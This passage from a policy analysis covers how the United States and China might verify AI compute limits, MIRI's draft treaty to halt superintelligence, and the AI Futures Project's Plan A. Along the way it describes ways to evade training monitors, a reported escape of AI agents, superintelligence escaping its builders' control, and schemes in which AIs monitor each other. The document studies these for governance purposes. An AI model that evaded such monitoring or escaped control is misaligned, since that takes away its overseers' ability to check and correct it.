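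When there is less time to respond, deterrence needs more monitoring. In Gan's example, this monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to about 32 months, while doubling it makes cooperation unworkable from the start. The numbers come from an invented scenario, so the exact months mean little. But the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that an agreement that is safe when the two governments sign it can become unsafe without anyone cheating. If the two countries are more evenly matched, the time is shorter still. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

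### Six layers of checking

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four questions: whether developers did the computing they declared, whether that computing followed the rules, whether the known data centres did anything else, and whether anyone has a hidden data centre. A sensible cheater will choose the violation that is hardest to detect. So if inspectors would catch a false declaration 90% of the time but a hidden site only 30%, the system's real chance of detecting cheating is about 30%, which is too low in the race example.

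Baker and colleagues propose six "layers": chip security features, network taps, sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each could in principle be used to answer all four questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a review for MIRI, covers many of the same methods and adds some simpler ones. The table combines the two sets of methods.

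| Method | What it observes | What it can miss | Intrusiveness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the code and data a chip ran | Anything, if someone breaks the chip's security | Low in theory, but both sides must trust the chip | Early versions exist, probably not secure against a state |
| Network taps | Data moving between chips, or in and out of a data centre | Work whose data does not cross the tapped cables | High unless the design hides the content | Parts on sale, pilots under way |
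| Power and heat sensors, with re-running of samples | Whether chips did about as much work as declared | Small diversions within the margin of error | Moderate; samples go to a secure cluster | Needs research |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | A small, loyal group | Moderate; staff need protected contact with inspectors | Could start soon |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent accounts | Well-prepared lies | Moderate | Could start soon |
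| National intelligence | Messages, purchases, hidden sites | Well-kept secrets | Hostile, but needs no permission | In use |
| Inspectors and cameras | The number and place of declared chips | Undeclared chips | High | Usable now, given access |
| Location checks by response time | Roughly where a chip is | Chips that are offline or whose security key someone has stolen | Low | Needs more secure chips |
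| Limits on data flow between chips | Whether chips exchange enough data for large training runs | Training that needs little communication | Low | Small prototype |
| Satellite images | Large buildings and cooling equipment | Small or disguised sites | Low | In use |

Chips that report on themselves would give the most detailed evidence, but they require the most trust. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips would cost $120 billion. China also has doubts about American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, which Nvidia denied.

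Separate devices avoid much of this problem because engineers can add them to existing data centres and design them purely for security. They provide less information, though, because what the chips are doing has to be inferred from outside.

Verification methods that rely on people reporting what they know need no new technology. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google named 1,254 to Gemini, so a project of that size would be hard to keep secret. But a Chinese engineer who told Americans about a secret government programme could be charged with espionage. Baker and colleagues suggest rewards, anonymous reports and regular meetings with inspectors, which would help only if the government allowed them. As AI takes over more research, fewer people will know enough to report anything.

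Scher and Thiergart find that most of the verification methods they review require years of research, but conclude that countries could still verify many agreements very soon if they had to. This is possible because inspectors with enough access can make up for missing technology. For example, a camera and a person counting chips can partly replace a secure chip. Governments that want an agreement quickly would therefore have to accept more intrusion, probably the condition they would like least.

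### Following one rule from declaration to breach

Suppose the two governments agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. This limit is hypothetical, but it falls within the range of 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ in the proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Checking compliance would work roughly as follows.

1. Each government declares its AI chips and data centres. Inspectors visit, count the chips and install cameras.
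2. Inspectors track new chips from the factory to a declared data centre. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, their memory and the machines that produce them.
3. Developers declare each large job and keep detailed records. They give inspectors only hashes of the records, short codes that would no longer match if someone changed the data.
4. Inspectors pick records at random. A cluster that both sides trust re-runs those pieces of work and checks the results against the hashes.
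5. Inspectors add up the work they can explain, compare it with what the chips could have done, and ask whether the remainder is big enough to hide a forbidden run.

The arithmetic of the last step shows how precise the checks must be. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a data centre with 100,000 chips would reach the ceiling in about 29 days. If inspectors can explain 95% of its work, the other 5% would take about 19 months to reach the ceiling, so the inspectors would have plenty of time. But 20 such data centres could combine their unexplained 5% and reach it in 29 days. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may need to monitor fairly small data centres, because several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could train one model together.

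Suppose that a developer trains a forbidden model on chips that it says are serving customers. An inspector asks for a random record, and the re-run does not produce the declared answer. This mismatch is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove a breach. Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that a mismatch might also come from a software error or from a cosmic ray changing a bit in memory. The agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every mismatch as cheating, but it will deter nobody if they accept every excuse.

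Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate, demand closer monitoring, pause the suspect chips and finally impose partial penalties. The governments would need to agree on these steps in advance and test the equipment long enough to know how often it gives false alarms. They would also have to move fast, because in the example above, a two-month investigation would finish well after the forbidden training run.

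### Prototypes and tests in 2026

The clearest published result concerns limiting data flow between groups of chips, which should make large training runs impractically slow while still allowing models to serve customers. Training one large model on many chips requires the groups to exchange updates constantly, but separate copies of a model can serve customers almost independently.

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested a proposed limit on data sent between machines, using four Nvidia A100 chips in two linked machines. Training sent about 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while answering text requests sent about 10 kilobytes. Among legitimate uses, image generation came closest to the proposed limit of one megabyte, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes.

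They then tried to evade the limit with a training method that shares updates only once every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the remaining bursts reached 150 to 200 megabytes a second, so the monitor still detected them.

This is a good result for a simple method, but four chips is a very small sample, and the tested software ran on the developer's own machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable", since the developer could falsify the readings. They also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, might escape the limit because much of it is running the model. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so this may be the most important gap.

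Network taps could catch more because they record what the chips send, not just how much. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway for all the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It gives inspectors hashes but no readable data, removes features of the traffic that could carry hidden messages, and doesn't require either side to trust a chip made by the other.

Random sampling keeps the number of checks manageable. If a developer has falsified 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. The gateway would make it hard to send the results of a forbidden training run out through the cables, but it would not stop the run itself inside the building.

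Cankaya and colleagues have published a specification rather than a finished device, and think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. Many of the parts already exist. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that companies sell optical splitters in volume and that fast taps run on trading networks such as the German stock exchange's.

Other engineers have started larger tests. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (mid-2026) describes a pilot that combines network taps with re-running work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes trials on a working cluster at a government-funded research institute, where an independent team will attack the equipment. The institute controls the test plan, which Lucid does not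 see in advance. That is the right way to test a security device, though a European research team is a much weaker opponent than the Chinese or American intelligence services.

Proving which version of a model is running is a narrower task that may be possible sooner. Researchers discussed it at a workshop in May, and *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that it looks feasible with current methods. Such proof would let an inspector confirm that a company had released the same model that testers approved, but not whether the company was training another model elsewhere.

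### Hidden sites

None of this equipment helps if the forbidden training happens in an undeclared building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detecting hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail as training needs fewer chips. Satellites can usually identify data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100 chips, because such sites need unusually large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hotel or hospital, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

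The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin. It comes mainly from one analysis, in which a computer program found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better than the program, but a government could also make a site harder to find than those in the sample, whose owners were not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that deliberate concealment could work even for sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding the larger ones would be difficult.

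Counting chips can also help with verification. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million unexplained. A million chips in one place would need roughly a gigawatt of power, which would be very hard to hide, but they could be split among 100 sites of 10,000 each.

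Under the hypothetical ceiling, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would need about 290 days for a forbidden run. That would give spies and whistleblowers a reasonable chance of detecting it, perhaps enough to pass the 39% threshold. A site with 100,000 chips would need only a month, but it would be much easier to find.

Tracking new chips should make it harder to supply hidden sites. It works best while almost all advanced chips come from TSMC in Taiwan. It becomes less effective as Huawei's production grows, because tracking Chinese chips from the point of manufacture requires inspectors inside Chinese factories. American export controls limit how many chips China has, but they may also make future verification harder by encouraging China to build those factories.

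### What inspections would expose

Inspections reveal secrets, which may be the objection that matters most to the two governments. The trained parameters of a leading model are worth billions of dollars and could fit on a few hard drives. Gan's calculation includes the money spent on monitoring but not the loss of security from being watched, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman regard as a main reason arms control is rare.

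Engineers have a fairly good way to inspect models and data without exposing them. In Cankaya's proposed system, the developer keeps the records, and any sample that inspectors choose goes into a sealed computing facility, which releases only an answer in a format both sides have agreed on, such as "compliant" or "not compliant". Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the cost of the hardware it monitors. But the design is still a draft, and both governments would have to believe that no one had hidden a transmitter or a flaw in the equipment.

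The locations of data centres are a different problem because inspectors cannot work without knowing them. Under the deterrence theory in the previous section, a list of declared data centres is also a list of targets for sabotage. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But both also had submarines that could survive an attack on those bases, and an AI project has no equivalent.

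Military computing is even harder to verify. If the agreement exempts it, a government can move forbidden training to a military site, but if the agreement covers it, foreign inspectors will want access to some of the country's most secret computers. A compute ceiling is less intrusive than most alternatives because inspectors need to know how much computation the chips did, not what it was for. Verifying rules about how people use a model would require much more detailed evidence.

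### Cheaper training and released models

Even a perfect system for monitoring large training runs would become less useful over time. If better methods cut the compute needed to train a given model by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about a ninth of that in two years. A hidden site with 10,000 chips could then train it in about 32 days instead of 290.

The governments could keep lowering the ceiling, but they would then have to inspect many more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably cannot prevent violations indefinitely, but see it as a way to monitor frontier AI and gain time to prepare defences before dangerous abilities spread.

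The system cannot cover models whose parameters developers have already released. Scher and Thiergart would monitor how people use a model by keeping its parameters inside a guarded data centre, which is impossible once anyone can download them. A violator could also improve a released model and so avoid the large training run that inspectors know how to detect. This matters particularly for an agreement with China, which relies on open models. Verification can still cover the next generation of models, but each powerful open release before an agreement reduces what the agreement can control.

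### Whether verification comes before political will

Scher and Thiergart suggest that good verification could help bring about agreements. The history of nuclear testing partly supports this. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests partly because the Soviet Union would not allow as many inspections as the United States wanted for telling explosions from earthquakes.

The effect of politics is clearer in a later treaty. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the size of underground nuclear tests, but the United States did not ratify the treaty for 16 years, largely because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, and in 1990 both countries ratified the treaty with stronger verification rules. American scientists had been working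 on detecting tests since the 1950s, but this progress came because Mikhail Gorbachev was willing to let foreign inspectors in.

Early research was still useful, because the methods were available when the politics changed. Amodo cites this history as a reason to build AI verification now. Funding so far has been small. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in 2024 for one main line of hardware research and $2 million to $10 million announced for related work in 2025, far less than companies spend on the chips.

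*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that the United States test some verification methods while enforcing its chip export controls. For example, a chip could answer signals from trusted servers. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds would show that the chip was less than 300 kilometres from the server. Such tests would give engineers practical experience and help Washington catch smugglers. But China would first encounter the technology as a tool for denying it chips, and might be reluctant to accept it later as a neutral way to check an agreement.

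The talks of 2023 to 2026 suggest that poor verification is only one obstacle. The two governments accepted the sentence on nuclear weapons agreed in Lima without any way to check it, because it required them to give up little. Limits on frontier AI would require a real sacrifice, and better sensors would not change Trump's wish to win the race. The agendas that Bessent and Yuyuan Tantian outlined did not include inspections of data centres.

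Verification would help most if both governments wanted limits and each doubted only that the other would keep them. A joint trial like the one in 1988 could help them prepare for that situation. Each country could let the other's engineers test a data-flow limit on one ordinary commercial data centre. The trial would expose few secrets, and both governments would learn how often the equipment raised false alarms and how easily a determined team could fool it.

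## A treaty to halt the development of superintelligence

Some researchers who work on verification want to use it to support a much stricter rule than a cap on the largest training runs. In November 2025, MIRI's governance team published a draft treaty with fifteen articles. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary, while people keep using existing AI. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, keeps the same limits.

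### What the draft forbids and permits

The draft bans superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce such a system, so in practice the draft limits the computation used for training. Unauthorised training beyond those limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

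| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² operations | Free of oversight |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only listed methods |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned above 10²³ operations |
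| Running existing models | Allowed |
| Owning AI chips equal to 16 Nvidia H100s or fewer | Allowed without monitoring |
| Owning a larger cluster | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

The ceiling of 10²⁴ is low. It is a hundredth of the hypothetical limit in the previous section, and DeepSeek used three times as much computation to train its V3 model. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded it. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and because better methods will make models of a given size more capable. Their treaty would let people keep running the older models, partly because many are open-weight.

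Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule on clusters would affect few individuals. By the draft's estimate, a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Governments would have 120 days to find all larger clusters, move them into declared facilities and register them. They would then update the register every 90 days. Companies would still own their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

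A limit on computation would not be enough for long by itself, because better training methods would soon allow developers to build more capable AI within it. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across unmonitored sites. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. They could continue with projects such as drug discovery and climate modelling, provided these did not advance general AI abilities.

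### Two governments in charge

The United States and China would be the first, and possibly only, members of an Executive Council. They would decide by consensus and pay for the organisation. They could amend the treaty without the consent of the treaty's other members, who could only make recommendations. A technical body would track chips, coordinate inspections and keep the list of approved training methods. Its director could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

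Suppose Canada has joined the treaty and a Canadian company wants to train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about as many as were used to train DeepSeek-V3.

1. Canada has to refuse. The technical body could make an exception for a medical system, but this model has no such narrow purpose.
2. The company can propose a smaller run of 8 × 10²³ operations. It must show the technical body all its code and data, and either the American or the Chinese inspectors can reject the plan. The technical body can also pause the run if the model develops worrying abilities.
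3. Suppose that the company instead hides 1,000 chips and starts the larger run in secret. At the speed assumed in the previous section, it needs about 87 days.
4. An employee reports the site, and another member complains. Canada has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain.
5. If the explanation is unconvincing, the Executive Council can order an inspection, and Canada must let the inspectors in within 24 hours.
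6. If they find a breach, the Council can take away the chips, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

This is quick enough to stop the run if the employee speaks up in the first two months. But the Council orders inspections only by consensus, so China could block the inspection if the company were Chinese, and the United States could block inspections of American sites. Inspectors would already be present at declared data centres, so the veto matters most for hidden ones, which are most in need of inspection.

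The draft takes its short-notice inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but not that treaty's rule that an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. The draft could adopt the same principle fairly easily. As written, it leaves the United States and China to rely on their own intelligence services when either suspects the other of hiding a project.

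### Countries outside the treaty

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. The draft treaty therefore gives other countries a strong reason to join. Members would refuse by default to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-members, and would recognise only members' right to run large AI data centres. Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, could accept inspections without formally joining, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

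A non-member that tried to build superintelligence would face trade, financial and visa sanctions, and members could appeal to the United Nations Security Council. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize chips or bomb a data centre. That member would have to state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

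A member could face the same treatment. It could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines.

The legal basis for attacking a non-member is weak. Scher and colleagues cite the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of a country that has not joined it, so the draft's rules might restrain the attacker, but the country under attack would not have to accept them.

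### What each government would have to believe

Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They expect that leaders who understand the danger will want to stop and will then need a prepared text. MIRI suggests that a crisis or near miss, public demand or better understanding among officials could create the political will quickly.

To accept the treaty, leaders would have to believe that superintelligence would probably escape the control of whoever built it, including their own engineers. A general belief that AI is dangerous would not be enough. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the treaty, contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over opponents, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill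 its owner too. A president who thinks American companies can control superintelligence will see the treaty as a demand to give up an enormous advantage.

The draft argues that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to persuade a government. The race example supports this. If the United States has the long lead described in the section on chip controls, it prefers an enforceable halt once it puts the risk above about 3.7%. If the lost benefits of better AI reduce the value of joint restraint from 4 to 1, the threshold rises to about 6.5%, which is still below 10%. The difficulty is convincing the American government that the risk is as high as 10%.

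Treaty advocates can show a sceptical leader respectable evidence, but it consists of expert opinion. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, but his company still builds frontier models, so a politician could reasonably wonder how seriously to take his estimate. The escape of AI agents in the summer was the kind of near miss MIRI has in mind, and it led to an incident channel but no limits on AI.

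China has more obvious reasons to sign, because the treaty would end a race that it is losing. China would also get half the seats on the Executive Council at first, a veto over changes, and inspectors inside American data centres. Sales of AI chips between members would normally be approved. This would bring China closer to the end of US export controls that it has wanted since 2022, although the draft does not oblige the United States to lift them.

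China would have to make large concessions, though. Selling chipmaking machines would need American consent, and the limits on chip research would keep Huawei well behind Nvidia. Chinese strategists who already see arms control as a way for the leading country to stay ahead would find plenty in the draft to support that view.

The United States would get less from the bargain. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would lose its technological lead, and that industry and financial markets would also suffer losses. In a talk, Scher compared AI with the ozone-destroying chemicals that governments phased out under the Montreal Protocol. The market for those chemicals was worth about $10 billion, while Nvidia alone was then worth about $4 trillion. Annual sales and share value aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to show that far more money is at stake in AI.

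An appendix to the draft describes how the two governments might get there in stages:

- They promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips.
- They set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and warn each other before large training runs.
- They negotiate limits on training and jointly test ways to check them.
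- They bring the full treaty into force.

By early December 2026 the two governments had announced a channel for incidents, which belongs to the second stage, but not the promise on cyberattacks or the exchange of reports. The first two stages require little sacrifice, but the third would require both governments to give up the race, and nothing in the first two explains why they would then be willing to. Scher and colleagues expect political will to grow along the way, and present the stages as one possible path rather than a recommendation.

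### Political support

The draft's main idea reached the US Congress on 23 September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would prohibit AI that exceeds human performance in most domains or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI.

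The bill's pause is meant to be temporary and starts at ten times the draft treaty's ceiling. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, which has been hard to define. The definition in an earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Prosecutors might have applied that wording to models already on sale, and violators of the bill could face up to 20 years in prison.

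Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The bill therefore depends on diplomacy. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says the bill would direct the government to seek international agreements. A binding American law would meet the Chinese demand that Washington restrain its own companies first. But if Beijing thought the risk was low, it would do better by racing ahead while American companies paused.

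*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, support the bill, but that it faced long odds in a Republican Congress. The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections may help, though Trump could still veto the bill. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Sanders compares the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. But Gorbachev also wanted limits, and both men already knew what the weapons could do.

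Opponents of the bill object that it would sacrifice the benefits of more advanced AI. ITIF (2026), a Washington technology policy think tank, calls a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would slow medical research and keep costs high for families. The draft treaty would preserve some of these benefits by allowing specialised systems and existing models, but it would forbid new general models that are better at science. Whether that loss is acceptable depends almost entirely on how likely a catastrophe is.

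Support in China is harder to judge. In 2024, Chinese scientists and executives signed on to a red line against self-improving AI, which is close to the draft's aim. The *Qiushi* article of November 2026 is close to MIRI's view of the danger, but neither commits the government to a halt. Xi's demand for permanent human control could justify a ban, or only more supervision of what Chinese companies build.

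### Breaking out

Even if both governments signed, the treaty might not hold. The most serious objection is the risk of breakout, in which one country rushes to build superintelligence before the others can stop it. A country that thinks it is close to superintelligence has a great deal to gain from a head start of a few months, and has reason to fear that its rival is thinking the same.

The draft leaves in place the chips needed for a breakout. A government could expel the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 chips and, at the speed assumed in the previous section, pass the 10²⁴ limit in about seven hours. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and closing the factories, which could make a breakout take a decade or more, but decided against it because people would lose the use of existing AI.

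The treaty's proponents would stop development while superintelligence is still some way off, and ban research so that a country that cheated would not start with better methods. Declared data centres would also be easy for other countries to watch and disable. These are good answers to the risk of a country breaking the treaty if the halt begins soon enough, but they get weaker with every new generation of models, because that country would start closer to superintelligence.

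The rule that a departing member must surrender its chips would probably work against a small country, but nobody could impose it on the United States or China without risking a war. The draft mentions a stronger option that would let each of them permanently shut off the other's chips. This would seriously hinder breakout, but each government would be giving its main rival the power to cripple part of its economy.

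Supporters can also reply that a government that signed because it believed nobody can control superintelligence has no reason to build it. This is true only as long as the government still believes that. If a new president put the risk at 2% instead of 10%, racing alone would again look better than restraint, as in the race example. A treaty meant to last for decades would have to survive many changes of leader.

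### Policing research

Scher calls banning AI research "only a little crazy", because governments already restrict research on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In the United States the closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. This may conflict with the constitutional right to free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before a higher court could settle the question. A ban on AI research would affect far more people and would probably be challenged in court quickly.

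The ban would also be hard to verify, which Scher counts among the plan's weak points. The draft estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. Large secret projects would probably be discovered, but a few people testing a new idea on ordinary computers might not be. Such an idea could matter a lot. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about seven.

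The bigger problem is that AI systems now do some of the research. In August 2025 Scher warned that verification would look very different once they did most of it, because inspectors would have to know what people were using the models for. By late 2026 the leading laboratories relied on AI agents for much of their engineering. The draft would let those models keep running and require inspectors to confirm that nobody is using them for prohibited research, but it leaves the technical body to work out how. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for such use to matter much. A treaty signed today would need much tighter rules on how people use existing models.

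### War over a data centre

The draft's threat of force resembles deterrence by sabotage, and Abecassis, who set out the conditions for that kind of deterrence, helped to write the draft. The treaty would meet one of those conditions much better than threats alone, because both governments would have agreed in advance to a clear line well short of superintelligence, a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. They could also ask inspectors whether the other side had crossed it before having to guess.

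The treaty would do less to prevent a war once someone broke it. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons. They acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would be far more dangerous than either response. Members might therefore decide not to act, and a determined government might count on that.

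MIRI replies that countries that understood the danger might attack even without a treaty, and that the treaty offers them inspections and a way to settle disputes first. The treaty could therefore make war less likely if the alternative is a race between two frightened governments, but it would make war more likely if neither government would otherwise be frightened enough to attack. The strength of the objection thus depends on how dangerous superintelligence is.

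### Enforcement inside China

Each member would have to set up an agency to track AI researchers and punish violations. In China, local officials would probably do much of the daily enforcement, but they often care more about investment and successful local companies than about rules from Beijing. During the clean-air campaign that began in 2013, officials in provinces such as Hebei under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. Chinese regulators also answer to the party, so they could not resist if its leaders chose to protect a laboratory.

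The clean-air campaign also suggests a reply, since enforcement improved when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. The Chinese government can usually impose a rule if it cares enough about it. The draft does not rely on independent Chinese regulators, because it would put American inspectors in the data centres. Local enforcement is therefore a manageable problem if China's leaders want the treaty to work, but no design for a domestic agency will help if they do not.

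Some of the draft's other requirements would be harder for Beijing to accept. China would have to let Americans interview its AI scientists, though a Chinese official could be present. It would also have to protect employees who reported violations to a foreign government, and other members would offer those employees asylum. Washington might dislike these terms almost as much, given how the United States has treated people who leak its secrets.

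### How the halt would end

The treaty has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift the restrictions once researchers had a multi-year record of solving alignment problems and broadly agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also suggest requiring strong protection against misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to continue development. The draft does not define how to judge whether these conditions have been met. Since the Executive Council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could prolong the halt indefinitely.

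Critics who prefer a supervised slowdown, such as the supporters of Plan A, argue that the research ban would also have to last longer because it would slow alignment research. Alignment researchers learn a lot from experiments on capable models, and under the treaty they would have to work mostly with old ones. The technical body could allow larger runs for safety evaluations, so the delay might be smaller than critics fear. Scher and colleagues add that more capable models might be too dangerous to experiment on, and that a treaty designed to last for decades can still end early if alignment turns out to be easy.

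As with parallel safety work, progress on alignment would make restraint harder to sustain, because each government would be more tempted to break the treaty as the risk of catastrophe fell. The two governments would therefore need to agree, well before it was safe to resume development, on how to do so.

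## A negotiated slowdown: the AI Futures Project's Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, proposes that the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and keep developing AI slowly in the meantime. It plans for how the slowdown ends, while MIRI's draft treaty would stop development and leave open how the halt ends. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, whose earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, described a race that ended in human extinction or in a few people gaining permanent power. The project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the new plan "a recommendation, not a prediction".

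Plan A is a year-by-year story with more than a dozen supplements on the details. Scott Alexander, who contributed to it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States makes only good decisions in the story, while other countries behave as they naturally would, which includes trying to cheat. The story is therefore an argument about what Beijing might accept, and it assumes that Washington wants a deal.

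### The story, from 2028 to 2040

In Plan A, a series of alarming AI models in the late 2020s convinces American officials that they have lost control of events. They also believe that China would overtake the United States if they slowed American companies alone, so the president proposes joint regulation. The dates below come from Alexander, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, the *AI 2040 transparency plan* and Kokotajlo's July interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

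| Date | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| 2028 | AI dominates the American presidential election |
| 2029 | The deal begins, and large-scale AI research stops for about six months |
| 2029–2031 | The two governments work out lasting rules |
| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger models under a ceiling that both governments raise together |
| 2033 | Americans begin to receive a "citizen's dividend" of $25,000 a year, which reaches $1.6 million in 2035 |
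| 2034 | Each side makes its new computing power easy to destroy if the deal fails |
| 2035 | Development pauses at AI as good as the top human experts |
| 2036–2037 | Only 8% of Americans still have jobs |
| 2040 | AI systems take over some powers of government, and work on superintelligence begins |

People keep using existing models during the stop in 2029. The pause in 2035 is more delicate, because Plan A estimates that without limits AI would go from expert level to superintelligence in only two months. The plan would hold development at expert level for about five years while vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment. They would stay in guarded data centres, and AIs from other companies and countries would watch them and report anything suspicious to people. If alignment is still unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely.

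In 2040, once researchers are confident that the AIs are aligned, the AIs get the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Human leaders keep control of ordinary policy. Alexander says the story moves on to superintelligence soon afterwards only "for narrative flow", and that humanity should wait until 2100 if the AIs advise it.

### Who watches, and who decides

The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones and move them into licensed data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. Plan A estimates that the governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. This is more optimistic than the estimate in the section on verification, which left about a million of 20 million chips unaccounted for. Kokotajlo expects the monitoring equipment to add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

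Companies would also have to publish their research, including their training methods and model designs, which Plan A calls "total research transparency". This should let outsiders spot dangerous work and companies in other countries catch up with the leaders. Developers would not release the trained parameters of frontier models, because criminals could remove the safeguards and a secret project could build on the models.

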